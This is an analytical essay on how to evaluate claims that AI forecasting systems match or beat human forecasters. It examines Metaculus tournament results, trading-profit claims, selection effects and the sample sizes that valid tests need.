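### The summer of 2026

By the summer of 2026, the bots' results looked strong even without a favorable choice of denominator. In July, Astral Codex Ten extended the trend on Metaculus's model leaderboard and estimated that the best AI systems should be scoring about 31, compared with 36 for the top Pros, which suggested parity in about six months. The post then used the Cup as a direct test.

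On August 20, eight days before the next Cup opened, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup. A bot called laertes led with 661 points. Two people were next, with 621 and 588, followed by bots from Cassi AI (557) and Mantic (533). On September 16, The Economist reported that AI now beats some of the best human forecasters. The August standings support that careful claim. In November, Alexander cited the report to support his broader claim that AI forecasters match or beat the best humans. The Cup is not strong enough evidence for the broader claim, because many of the best human forecasters do not enter, and those who do may not give it their full effort. De Neufville, whose company was among the successful entrants, compares Cup results to exhibition matches.

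The order of the leaders is weak evidence of their relative skill. The interval around the winning bot's average in the spring tournament implies that its score varied by about 32 points from question to question. Over the 2025 Cup's 60 questions, luck of that size would typically move a total by about 32 × √60, or 250 points. The leaders faced the same questions and would have shared some of that luck, but only 128 points separated first place from fifth.

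### Why contests reward gambling

Metaculus's scores reward honest probabilities on average, as the Brier score does, but a contest rewards finishing near the top. Nuño Sempere and Alex Lawsen argued in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) that prizes for the top few places gave people in Metaculus tournaments a reason to misreport their probabilities and withhold useful information. For a start-up, publicity may matter more than the prize money. Mantic got a story in the Guardian for finishing eighth, which it would not have got for finishing 40th.

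The effect is strongest when one uncertain event decides many questions, as in Paleka and colleagues' example of a single election that settles a whole set. Suppose ten equally skilled forecasters compete for first place in a 60-question Cup. Ten of the questions depend on one event with a 50% chance, such as whether a government falls. Nine forecasters honestly answer 50% on all ten. The tenth picks a side at random and gives that side 90%.

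The site scores each forecaster against the rest of the field, so honest answers on these ten questions earn about zero. If the gambler is right, each question earns 100 × ln(0.9/0.5), or 59 points, for a total of 588. If the gambler is wrong, each question loses 100 × ln(0.5/0.1), or 161 points, for a total loss of 1,609. On average, the gambler loses 511 points, almost as many as Mantic's bot had earned in the Cup by August 20.

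The gamble is still a good bet for someone who cares only about first place. If luck on the other questions moves each forecaster's total independently by about 250 points, an honest forecaster has a 10% chance of winning. The gambler has about a 39% chance, because winning the gamble adds 588 points, which is usually enough to beat the other nine. Losing it subtracts 1,609 points and puts the gambler far down the table, but for someone who wants only to win, that is no worse than finishing second. The winner of the 2022 contest, who admitted to choosing answers this way, understood the incentive correctly.

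This can affect a ranking even if nobody gambles on purpose. A bot that is overconfident about one subject will have a disastrous or an excellent season depending on how events turn out, and in a field of 274 bots, some will be lucky. Their developers may believe the result reflects skill, but the bots will probably do worse the next season, because the luckiest forecasters in any selected group fall back toward the average.

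The contest between Pros and bots is better protected, because taking the median of ten bots limits the influence of any single extreme forecast, and Metaculus gives less weight to some of the bots' questions when their outcomes are likely to be linked. But the Pros' questions come from the same weekly batches as the other questions, so one event could affect both sets. A bot that guessed right about that event could earn its place on the team and then score well against the Pros through the same luck.

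A single top finish in the Cup is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster is the best, and fairly weak evidence that it is among the best, unless it also does well in other seasons. Several of the leading bots have done well in more than one. Laertes was on the team that faced the Pros in spring 2026 and was leading the summer Cup in August, and Cassi AI's bot came sixth in the spring tournament. Mantic's bot has the longest record of the three. It made the bot team in mid-2025, came eighth in that summer's Cup, finished fourth among 173 bots the next spring and was fifth in the Cup in August 2026. Luck could explain one of those four results, but it is a poor explanation for all of them.

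## Betting and trading profits as proof of skill

Most people find profits easier to understand than tournament scores, so the two profit claims that Scott Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten in July 2026 got more attention than most benchmarks. One start-up founder said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and another said his was beating the stock market by 25%.

The first claim comes from Preseen, whose bot had placed third in that spring's Metaculus Cup. Agarwal (2026), in *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions*, names the founder, Theo Summer, and puts the final sum at "roughly $1.9 million". Agarwal led Preseen's first round of investment, so he has a stake in the claim. His post doesn't include an account statement or give the number of bets or the amount deposited. The second claim comes from FutureSearch, which publishes its trading results.

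Alexander believed both founders. He had long expected AI to pass the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027, and thought this would show up as large trading profits. He also argued that software can look for mispriced contracts in hundreds of markets a week, while a person needs hours to study each one and can often bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. Finance may suit AI especially well, since Preseen's bot had beaten every human in Market Pulse, Metaculus's finance tournament. When Alexander asked the Kalshi trader whether he could repeat the feat, the trader said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money and rivals with similar AIs were competing for the rest.

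### What profit can and cannot measure

Profit has advantages as evidence of forecasting skill. Nobody can leak the result of a bet on an open question, and an audited account that lists every deposit and withdrawal is much harder to fake than a screenshot. Profit also measures an edge over the market price. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, costs *c*, and has a true probability *p* of paying. The buyer's expected profit is *p* − *c*, minus fees, so a bot that copies the price has no edge and loses money on fees.

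As Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prediction Arena*, a correct bet at 99 cents is almost no evidence of skill, while a correct bet at 20 cents suggests that the trader knew something the crowd did not. A trader has to win such bets repeatedly to show skill, though, because about one in five will win if the price is right.

Traders can also profit without forecasting well. Some have inside information. Fortune (2026) reports that Kalshi caught an employee of the YouTube star MrBeast making insider trades, although nothing suggests that either founder did so. Others earn the gap between buying and selling prices by posting offers that impatient traders accept. Profit also depends on which bets a trader makes and how large they are. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) kept the forecaster fixed in a small replay of past markets and still got better results by changing the choice and size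 of bets.

A good forecaster can also fail to make a profit. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that if everyone trades with similar AIs, the opportunities will vanish. The bots would be as accurate as before, but they could not profit because the price would be just as accurate.

### The chance of multiplying a stake by luck

If prices are fair, no betting strategy changes the expected value of an account. Suppose a gambler starts with a stake *S*, never adds money, never borrows, and stops on reaching *k* times the stake. Let *q* be the chance of getting there. The account's expected final value is then at least *q* × *kS*, and since it must equal *S*,

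*q* ≤ 1/*k*

The mathematician Jean Ville published a general version of this result in 1939. It holds no matter how the gambler chooses bets, and fees only reduce the chance.

Turning $35 into $2 million means multiplying it by about 57,000, and a gambler betting at fair prices has at most about a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing that. Repeatedly betting the whole account on 50-cent contracts comes close to this limit. Sixteen wins in a row would turn $35 into $2.29 million, and the chance of that is 1 in 65,536. If a million people gambled this way, about 15 would succeed on average, compared with at most about 17 under any strategy.

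The number of people who have tried is unknown. Kalshi gained 2 million users in the few months after the 2024 election (O'Shea, 2025, *Kalshi CEO Tarek Mansour, The Future of Prediction Markets*). Most of them surely bet small amounts or withdrew their winnings long before they had a fortune. If one in a hundred users had kept betting their whole balance, luck would produce at most 0.35 such winners on average. A lucky fortune of this size is therefore unlikely but not absurd.

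Summer's other results make luck alone a less likely explanation. Besides the Market Pulse win, Agarwal reports that his bot won Metaculus's fall 2025 bot tournament against 163 others. A lucky gambler drawn from Kalshi's users would almost never have built such a bot. (Preseen's bot had a worse summer, and was 40th in the Cup when Alexander wrote his post.)

The multiple is 57,000 only if $35 was all the money Summer ever put in. If he had added $20,000 along the way, the multiple would be about 100, and a gambler would have up to a 1% chance of reaching it by luck. Similarly, someone who deposited $5,000, lost all but $35 and then made $2 million could truthfully describe the last stretch as turning $35 into $2 million, but the original deposit would have grown only 400-fold.

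### Why the number of bets matters

Skill could also produce the reported gain. Suppose a trader finds 50-cent contracts that pay out 60% of the time and bets 20% of the account on each, the share that maximizes long-run growth. Each bet adds an average of

0.6 × ln(1.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.8) ≈ 0.020

to the logarithm of the account. Multiplying the account by 57,000 means adding 10.95, which would take about 540 bets, or 18 a week for seven months. An automated trader could do that.

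Even then, luck would have a large effect on the final sum. After 540 bets, the standard deviation of its natural logarithm is about 4.6, or a factor of roughly 100. Traders with the same skill could easily finish with $20,000 instead of $2 million, so the size of the fortune is weak evidence of its owner's skill.

The account history could help distinguish a skilled trader from a lucky gambler. By the time the account reached $1 million, a 20% bet would be $200,000, far more than most mispriced contracts can absorb. With $5,000 bets and the same edge, the average profit would be $1,000 per bet, so the second million would take about 1,000 bets. A skilled trader's record should therefore contain many hundreds of bets, while a gambler could have reached $2 million in 16 bets.

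Many small wins are much stronger evidence of skill than a few large ones. A trader whose true win rate on 50-cent bets is 55% is about 4.6 times (1.1¹⁶) as likely as a coin flipper to win 16 in a row. If someone places 2,000 independent $1 bets at the same price and wins 1,100, the profit is only $200, but the 55% trader is about 22,000 times as likely as the coin flipper to produce that record.

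### FutureSearch's published record

FutureSearch began with simulated bets, described in *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* (2026). Its AI forecast 153 Kalshi markets in February and bet on those where its probability differed enough from the price. The simulation counted only the shares that traders were offering at acceptable prices, which made it more realistic than assuming that every order would be filled.

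The 24 bets it chose were not independent. Four of them, with about $15,700 of the roughly $50,000 invested, would do better if Jasmine Crockett beat James Talarico for the Democratic Senate nomination in Texas.

On its market page, FutureSearch (2026) reports these results, with $100,000 as the starting sum for each of the three prediction-market accounts:

| Portfolio | Period | Return | Settled bets |
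|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, simulated | Feb 26–Aug 11, 2026 | +49.8% | 44 won, 39 lost |
| Kalshi, real money | Jun 9–Aug 11, 2026 | +5.9% | None |
| Polymarket, simulated | Apr 24–Aug 11, 2026 | −19.6% | 24 won, 21 lost |
| US shares, simulated | Aug 5, 2025–Aug 10, 2026 | +27.5% (S&P 500: +23.5%) | Not applicable |

In July, Alexander heard that the company was beating Kalshi and Polymarket by margins similar to its 25% in shares. The August figures support this for simulated bets on Kalshi but not for Polymarket. The page also lists 214 positions, including the losing ones, so readers can see which ones made the money.

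The largest gain came from a bet that FutureSearch expected to lose. It gave Chong Won-oh an 87% chance of winning the Seoul mayoral election, but bought contracts at 10 cents each that would pay $1 if he lost. He lost, and the simulated account made $26,609 on a stake of about $2,960. If his chance of losing was exactly 13%, as FutureSearch estimated, the average profit from such a bet would be 3 cents a contract, or about $890 in total, so nearly all the gain was luck. The list doesn't include the bet's platform. If it was Kalshi, the bet accounted for more than half of that portfolio's gain. If it was Polymarket, that portfolio's loss would have been about 46% without the bet.

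Many of the other bets were linked. For example, FutureSearch made five bets that the United States and Iran would not reach a permanent peace deal by five different dates. The bet with the earliest date made about $2,100, and the other four all lost, costing about $14,100. The 83 settled bets on Kalshi therefore carry less information than 83 independent ones.

The stock portfolio buys the company that looks most undervalued in each industry and bets against the half that look least attractive. It is meant to profit whether the market rises or falls. FutureSearch's *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* reported a Sharpe ratio of 3.1 for it in May 2026. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above a safe interest rate, divided by the standard deviation of the returns, so steadier gains produce a higher ratio. By August the portfolio's ratio had fallen to 1.45, slightly below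 the S&P 500's 1.51.

The standard error of a Sharpe ratio measured over one year is about 1, so a true ratio of 0 or 3 would fit the August figure. The return also leaves out commissions, dividends and the cost of borrowing shares to sell short. It is still unclear whether the portfolio has an edge.

FutureSearch's contest results are stronger evidence of its skill. Its results page, FutureSearch (2026), lists second place among 284 entrants in Metaculus's summer bot tournament, along with less flattering results such as 19th of 506 entries on ForecastBench.

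### The best of many strategies

A company can test many trading strategies and show investors only the best. Suppose *N* strategies have no edge and their measured Sharpe ratios follow a bell curve. The best will on average be about

(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*N*e))

standard deviations above the mean. Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The answer is 1.57 for 10 strategies, 2.53 for 100 and 3.26 for 1,000. The same formula applies to a crowd of equally skilled traders, the most successful of whom becomes famous.

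In 2014 David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado used this idea to create the deflated Sharpe ratio, which asks whether a result is better than the best that luck would be expected to produce. If daily returns follow a bell curve, it is

Φ[(*SR* − *SR*₀) √(*T* − 1) / √(1 + *SR*²/2)]

where *SR* is the observed daily Sharpe ratio, *SR*₀ is the expected best one from strategies with no edge, *T* is the number of days, and Φ turns a number of standard deviations back into a probability. The full formula also adjusts for returns that are lopsided or prone to extremes. Researchers usually want a value of at least 95%.

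Suppose a company advertises a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 2 over a year of 250 trading days. That is a daily ratio of 2/√250, or about 0.126.

| Strategies tried | Best yearly Sharpe ratio expected from luck | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 98% |
| 10 | 1.57 | 66% |
| 100 | 2.53 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 11% |

The same record is good evidence of skill if the company tried one strategy and almost none if it tried 100. Even if all 100 were worthless, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one reached a ratio of 2. The calculation depends on an honest count of the strategies tried, and 100 very similar strategies should count as fewer than 100.

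### Vanished funds and the mailing scam

Selection effects distorted investment records long before AI. Fund companies tend to close their worst mutual funds or merge them into better ones, so a database that lists only today's funds leaves out those results. In 1995 the economist Burton Malkiel found that US stock funds that survived to 1991 had earned about 1.4 percentage points a year more over the previous decade than all US stock funds, including those that had disappeared.

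Some fund companies start several small funds privately and open only the successful ones to the public. Richard Evans reported in 2010 that such funds beat others by 3.5 percentage points a year, after adjusting for risk, during the private period. The advantage disappeared once the public could invest.

An old swindle does the same thing on purpose. A promoter writes to 32,000 people, telling half of them that a share will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. The following week he writes only to the 16,000 who received the correct prediction, and splits them again. After five weeks, 1,000 people have received five correct predictions in a row, all made in advance, and he asks them to pay for the sixth. They cannot see the other 31,000 people, each of whom received a wrong prediction.

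The British illusionist Derren Brown showed how convincing a selected winning streak can be in a 2008 television program. He gave 7,776 people different combinations of tips for five horse races with six runners each, so one person was certain to receive five winners.

Journalists can create a milder selection effect without deceiving anyone, because traders who lose their stake rarely make the news. Michigan Public's *They quit their day jobs to bet on current events* (2026) opens with a 25-year-old who said he had made $100,000 on prediction markets in a month.

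### Experiments that publish every result

Some researchers avoid the problem by naming the traders in advance and reporting every trader's results. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, six leading language models each received $10,000 of real money to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model could search the web, take notes and trade in markets from a fixed list of 29 types. From February 9, the models also traded on Polymarket, where they could choose any market.

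| Model | Kalshi trades | Kalshi return | Polymarket return | Share of settled Polymarket bets won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | −16.0% | −0.09% | 10.5% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | 424 | −20.0% | −1.85% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | −20.5% | −0.42% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −25.9% | −2.68% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | −30.5% | −1.81% | 14.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | −30.8% | 0% | No trades |

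All six models lost money on Kalshi, and none made a profit on Polymarket. The share of bets won was a poor guide to profit. Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled bets on Polymarket and still lost money, while GLM-4.7 won 10.5% and nearly broke even. This can happen because the win rate needed to profit depends on the price paid, from more than 90% for contracts bought at 90 cents to a little more than 5% for contracts bought at 5 cents.

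The choice of end date could have made a loss look like a success. On February 6, Grok 4.20's Kalshi account was up 15.5%, which could have been presented in a report that day as an annual return above 700%. The account then fell by nearly a third, to 20% below its starting value.

The paper's abstract has a similar problem, although the paper reports every result. The abstract highlights Gemini 3.1 Pro's 6.02% gain in three days of simulated trading on Polymarket. The three other newer models tested over those days returned 0.30%, −0.02% and −10.06%. Zhang and colleagues warn that three days are too few for any statistical conclusion.

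Trading costs explain part of the losses. The gap between the buying and selling price is often 2 to 5 cents, so a model that buys at 50 cents and can sell only at 48 has lost 4% even if the market hasn't moved. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed past Kalshi trading in cryptocurrency, weather and sports with realistic fees. In these replays, trading without regard to costs could lose money, while a simple rule that accounted for fees could stay competitive. The test also included a trader that acted at random, a useful baseline that most profit claims lack.

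Even in a complete ranking, the leader's result needs a correction for luck. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ranks 21 language models by profit on shares and Polymarket. If all 21 were equally good and their results were independent, the leader would still finish about 1.9 standard deviations above the average.

The models in Prediction Arena had a standard prompt and basic tools, and their developers have since released much stronger models. The losses in Prediction Arena are therefore weak evidence of what a specialized system can earn in late 2026. FutureSearch's real-money account on Kalshi is more relevant because the company has published its full trading history, but none of the account's 70 open bets had settled by mid-August.

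## What the cases share, and standards for testing a claim

Most claims of exceptional forecasting have too few settled results to support them, as with FutureSearch's real-money account. The table compares seven of these claims, and its third column gives the denominator if outsiders can find it.

| Claim | Questions | Denominator | Comparison | Live or backtest | Repeated on new questions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
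| A swarm named the Derby's first four horses (2016) | 1 race | Unknown; hundreds of swarms by 2017 | Five track experts | Live | Yes; it failed in 2017 |
| Superforecasters beat Polymarket on Senate races (2026) | 16 races | 35 races that year | Market price | Live | Only on other topics, such as interest rates |
| FiveThirtyNine is superhuman (2024) | 177 | Unknown number of versions | Metaculus crowd | Backtest | Yes, by a critic; it lost clearly |
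| The AIA Forecaster matches superforecasters (2025) | 498 forecasts | Several designs, compared on the same questions | Superforecaster median | Backtest | Partly; 64 live markets, against prices |
| AI has likely matched superforecasters on ForecastBench (2026) | 57 market and about 110 dataset questions for the humans | 527 entries | Superforecaster median from 2024 | Live, but two years apart | Not yet; a new human round is due |
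| Pros beat bots on Metaculus (spring 2026) | 99 | 173 bots; team chosen on other questions | Ten Pros | Live | Yes; nearly level again in summer |
| An AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi (2026) | Unpublished | Unknown number of traders | Market price | Live | No; the founder said he could not |

Unanimous A.I. and the Kalshi trader committed to their predictions before the outcomes were known, so hindsight cannot explain their success. But outsiders cannot count the swarms that were wrong or the traders who lost their stakes. The developers of FiveThirtyNine and the AIA Forecaster published the size of their tests, but these were backtests, and later information may have leaked into them. AIA Labs measured this leakage, which is one reason to give its result more weight.

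ForecastBench rules out leaked answers, but its human panel dates from 2024, and the system the Forecasting Research Institute named was the best of several hundred entries. Metaculus's contest between Pros and bots largely avoided these problems, so its results deserve the most trust. They are also the least dramatic, because the gap between Pros and bots was too small to show which side was better in either 2026 season.

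In nearly every row, the test was too small for the claim.

### How many questions a test needs

Suppose one forecaster's true average advantage over another is Δ, and the differences between their scores on each question have a standard deviation of σ. Over *n* questions, the standard error of the average difference is σ/√*n*. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the result is statistically significant when the measured average difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

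The measured gap is as likely to fall below the true gap as above it. If the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the test will therefore miss it half the time. To find it 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting Δ equal to 2.80σ/√*n* and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 7.84 × (σ/Δ)²

Suppose a forecaster says 50% for events that really have a 50% chance, while a rival says 60% every time. The rival's Brier score is worse by 0.11 when the event does not happen and better by 0.09 when it does. The average gap is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so by the formula it takes 784 questions to show reliably that a forecaster who is exactly right beats one who is always off by ten percentage points.

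FiveThirtyNine led the crowd by 0.0018. With the same standard deviation, reliably detecting a gap that small would take about 24,000 questions. With 12,000 questions, the gap would equal two standard errors, and a test would still miss it about half the time.

The same formula gives the smallest gap that a test can reliably detect, 2.80σ/√*n*. If the standard deviation is 0.1, a test with FiveThirtyNine's 177 questions could reliably detect only gaps of 0.021 or more, nearly 12 times the gap its developers reported. The spring Metaculus contest could reliably detect only gaps of about 5 points or more, and the Pros led by 1.25 points.

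Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, worked out where σ comes from when the opponent is a market. If the market price is *b*, the forecaster says *p* and the event's true chance is *q*, then

σ = 2 × |*b* − *p*| × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

The calculation assumes that the forecaster disagrees with the price by 15 percentage points on events with an even chance. It tests only whether the forecaster is better than the market, which takes fewer questions than a two-sided test. Detecting an edge of 0.02 then requires 348 questions, and detecting an edge of 0.01 requires 1,392.

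Their formula also shows that a question provides no evidence when the forecaster repeats the price, because the gap and its standard deviation are then both zero. Forecasts on nearly settled questions tend to be close to the price, so a test with many such questions provides less evidence than its question count suggests.

Links between questions raise all these numbers. If questions come in groups of *m*, the reasoning used for the Senate races means multiplying *n* by the factor below, where ρ is the correlation within a group:

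1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the 784 questions become about 2,900 and the 24,000 about 90,000.

A weak correlation among all the questions can be worse than a strong correlation within groups. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, the effective sample can never exceed 1/ρ, however many questions the tester adds. At a correlation of 0.001, the test needs about 3,600 questions instead of 784. At 0.002, the effective sample can't exceed 500, so the test can never reach 784. The tester can fix this only by adding questions from another period, when different events are driving the news.

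### What to settle before the first forecast

Before testing a forecasting system, its developers should state what they plan to claim and which humans they mean to beat. Otherwise they can run the test, see which opponents the system beat and write the headline to match. FiveThirtyNine's developers had evidence about the Metaculus crowd, but the public read a claim about humans in general.

The advance statement should also name the scoring method, because that can decide the winner. Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *WORLDCUP ARENA*, had six language models predict all 104 matches of the 2026 men's soccer World Cup, then added up the same predictions in five ways. Anthropic's Claude finished first in three of them, OpenAI's GPT in one, and ByteDance's Seed in one. Every model was the best on at least one of the 34 match days, so each developer could have truthfully advertised a win.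 Wang and colleagues had fixed their main scoring weights before the tournament, so their overall ranking means more than the other four.

Anyone who plans to claim parity should also choose the equivalence margin beforehand, which Schoenegger and colleagues did not do. A parity test needs slightly more data. For an 80% chance of showing parity when two forecasters really are equal, the formula replaces 7.84 with 8.57 and Δ with the margin.

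Forecasts should be on public record before the outcomes, whereas Good Judgment published its Senate comparison afterward.

### Sealed forecasts

A company that sells forecasts would give them away by publishing them early, but it can seal them instead. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov built sealing into Foresight Arena, a contest for AI forecasters on Polymarket questions. The forecaster's program combines the probabilities with a long random number and runs them through a hash function, which turns any data into a short string of characters. Changing one probability produces a completely different string, and nobody can work backward from the string to the probabilities.

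The forecaster publishes the fingerprint before the deadline and reveals the probabilities and the random number afterward. Anyone can then run the hash function on them and check that the result matches the fingerprint. The contest allows only 10,001 possible probabilities per question, so without the random number a rival could compute the fingerprint of every possible answer to a single question and see which one matched.

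Foresight Arena stores the fingerprints on a public blockchain, so the organizers cannot quietly change them either. It also records the market price at the deadline and scores each forecaster by how much its Brier score beats the price's. Good Judgment could have used a simpler version for the Senate races by posting one fingerprint on any site that reliably dates its posts.

Sealing a forecast proves that it existed before the outcome, but not that it was the forecaster's only one. Someone could seal opposite forecasts under several names and advertise only the winner, as the promoter in the mailing scam did with his letters. Foresight Arena limits each address to one set of forecasts per round, but anyone can join with a new address. Organizers who want to prevent this need to know who their entrants are. They should also count a sealed forecast as a failure if the forecaster never reveals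 it.

Foresight Arena has not yet shown how well any AI forecasts. The leaderboard that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov published in April 2026 came from a simulation where names such as "gpt-5-2" referred to invented forecasters. They say so clearly, but someone who saw only the table could mistake it for a ranking of real models.

### The same test for both sides

The AI and the human forecasters should answer the same questions at the same time with access to the same information. ForecastBench's long chain of estimates and the outdated market prices that Hsieh and colleagues used show what goes wrong otherwise. Conditions can't be perfectly equal, but Metaculus publishes the time each side had so readers can judge.

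The results should include the score for copying the market price, which three-quarters of ForecastBench's entries failed to beat. Dominus wants the institute to draw this score as a line on its leaderboard, and argues that any test that gives the AI a strong starting answer should likewise show the score for copying that answer. Paleka and colleagues propose openly giving every forecaster the market price and scoring only what the forecaster adds to it. That would remove the advantage of a bot that finds the price through its own search.

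Other tests have a benchmark equivalent to the market price. In the World Cup test, backing the bookmakers' favorite in every match would have picked the right result 64.4% of the time, while the six models averaged 63.9%. Comparing the models only with random guessing, which gets 33.3%, would have made them look highly skilled.

### Counting everything

Researchers should publish every forecast, every entry and every failed version. Unanimous A.I. published no such record of its swarms. Missing forecasts can also distort comparisons, because a bot that crashes on complicated questions will have a better average than one that answers them badly. ForecastBench lists only systems that answer at least 95% of the questions and, according to Dominus, fills each gap with a forecast of 50%. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026), which also tested language models on the World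 Cup, kept every failed request and unusable answer in its public data.

Few papers are this open. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* cites an audit of 12 benchmark papers, some of which did not describe the program surrounding the model. None of the eight papers on agents reported what the runs cost.

When many forecasters compete, the analysis should correct for their number. Schröder and colleagues compared seven models in pairs, for a total of 21 tests. To limit the chance of even one false finding, they used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 21, the next smallest by 20 and so on. The smallest corrected p-value was 0.055, for GPT-5.5 against a model from Mistral. The uncorrected value must have been about 0.003, which would have looked like strong evidence if they had reported only that pair. Researchers can avoid the correction by naming one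 entry in advance and testing it alone on later questions.

Confidence intervals should account for linked questions, such as the Senate races. A common method is to repeatedly sample whole groups of linked questions at random, instead of single questions, and see how much the result varies. Wang and colleagues had 4,368 predictions about matches, but they sampled from the 104 matches rather than the individual predictions, because one surprising goal can spoil several predictions at once. By that method, Claude would come first in only 54% of repeated tournaments.

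### A second period and a declared interest

A success should count for much more once the forecaster has repeated it on questions from a new period. Paleka and colleagues add that a backtester needs several forecast dates as well as several resolution periods, because one unknown event may decide questions that resolve in different years if the forecasts all date from the same moment. For example, forecasts made in September 2024 about 2025 and 2026 would all depend on who won that November's election.

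People who announce results should disclose who profits from them, so that readers can better guess which results a company would have kept to itself. A financial interest doesn't make a result wrong, and both Good Judgment and FutureSearch have published useful corrections of other people's claims.

### What live tests achieve and cost

The two World Cup studies show how much of this is already practical. Wang and colleagues updated a file on each of the 48 teams throughout the tournament and gave all six models identical instructions. They collected the predictions before each kickoff, so the models could search the web without finding the result. A website shows the predictions match by match. The downloadable data include the questions and answers but not the models' predictions, which the team keeps for audit, so outsiders cannot easily recheck the scores.

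Schröder and colleagues asked models for probabilities, which carry more information than a single pick. Their software requested forecasts at fixed times, stored each one with its date and instructions, and added the outcome only afterward. They varied the model, timing, wording and web access, and all 8,736 resulting forecasts are public.

The score for each match is the sum of the squared errors for a home win, a draw and an away win, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and giving each result a one-third chance scores 0.667. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.497 with forecasts made two hours before kickoff, and the bookmakers' final odds scored 0.498. Gemini was the best of seven models, so luck probably helped it, but it is still impressive that a general-purpose model matched bookmakers at soccer.

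Web access improved the forecasts by 0.023 and added about 11 cents to the cost of each one. Half of the 8,736 forecasts had it, so it added only about $480 to the cost of the tournament.

The number of matches limited how much the forecasts could show. The seven models' probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943, so the 8,736 forecasts contained far less information than the same number of independent forecasts would. The two studies also covered the same 104 matches, so they do not independently confirm that AI was about level with the bookmakers.

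Schröder and colleagues' interval for the benefit of web access implies a standard deviation of about 0.09 per match. If the gap between two models varied as much, a test would need about 680 matches to detect a difference of 0.01. The team plans to cover the English Premier League and the German Bundesliga, which together play 686 matches a season.

Neither study included human forecasters, so neither shows whether AI beats people, as opposed to bookmakers' odds. Human forecasters are the expensive part of a live test. Metaculus can attract bots with $175,000 in prizes a year, but it also needs ten Pros who will research 99 questions each season.

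### Objections to strict standards

A live test of 784 questions would take more than two and a half years at the Metaculus Pros' pace of about 300 questions a year, and by then developers would have replaced every model in the test several times. Developers will therefore keep using backtests while they build models, and the strict rules are meant for public claims about beating humans.

A test can also measure a developer's performance instead of a single model's. Metaculus lets bot makers switch to newer models during a season, so its results are less useful for judging any one model.

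Long-range forecasts are harder to test. Scott Alexander asked the AI systems of FutureSearch and Preseen whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, and they gave chances of 7% and 8.8%. A human superforecaster told him 5% to 10%. Astral Codex Ten presents the agreement as encouraging, but nobody can score the forecasts until 2040. Agreement between AI systems is also weak evidence of accuracy, since the models in the World Cup test gave very similar probabilities whether they were right or wrong.

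Alexander himself set aside the systems' low estimates for a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, because he thought such questions were probably outside what the systems are good at. He may be right, but no existing test can confirm it. Testers can record long-range forecasts now and score them once the outcomes are known, as ForecastBench does with forecasts up to ten years ahead. By then nobody will be using the systems tested, but the results could show whether skill on short-range questions carries over to longer ones. Until then, anyone who claims superhuman forecasting should state the time range of the questions behind the claim.

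Strict rules could also favor large organizations, which can afford long tests and careful records. So far, though, amateurs have done well in the contests with the strictest rules. Hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots in Metaculus's spring 2026 season, including two of the top three. According to a survey after the fall 2025 season (Metaculus, 2026), some makers of top-ten bots had worked on them for less than 40 hours, and the 15 best prize winners spent about $1.40 per question. At that price, forecasting 784 questions costs about $1,100. A hobbyist can afford to compete because Metaculus writes the questions, keeps the records and recruits the Pros. Without such a platform, a small team could not pay for a human panel, so under the rules it could not claim to beat people.

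Some people would use profit as the test instead of all these rules. Paleka and colleagues recommend that developers of a finished system try to make money on prediction markets and report the results by topic and time range.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov object that profit also depends on how people trade. They cite the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which the six models lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi but only 1.1% on Polymarket. The models' judgment could hardly have differed that much between the two sites. M6, a forecasting competition on financial markets, also showed that forecasting accurately and making profitable decisions are different skills.

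Profit is a good test of whether a forecaster can exploit errors in market prices but a poor test of accuracy on the many questions that have no market. Traders could meet both sides' concerns by publishing the probability behind each bet along with the account's full trading record. FutureSearch already does much of this, but a complete record would also include its probabilities for the markets where it chose not to bet.
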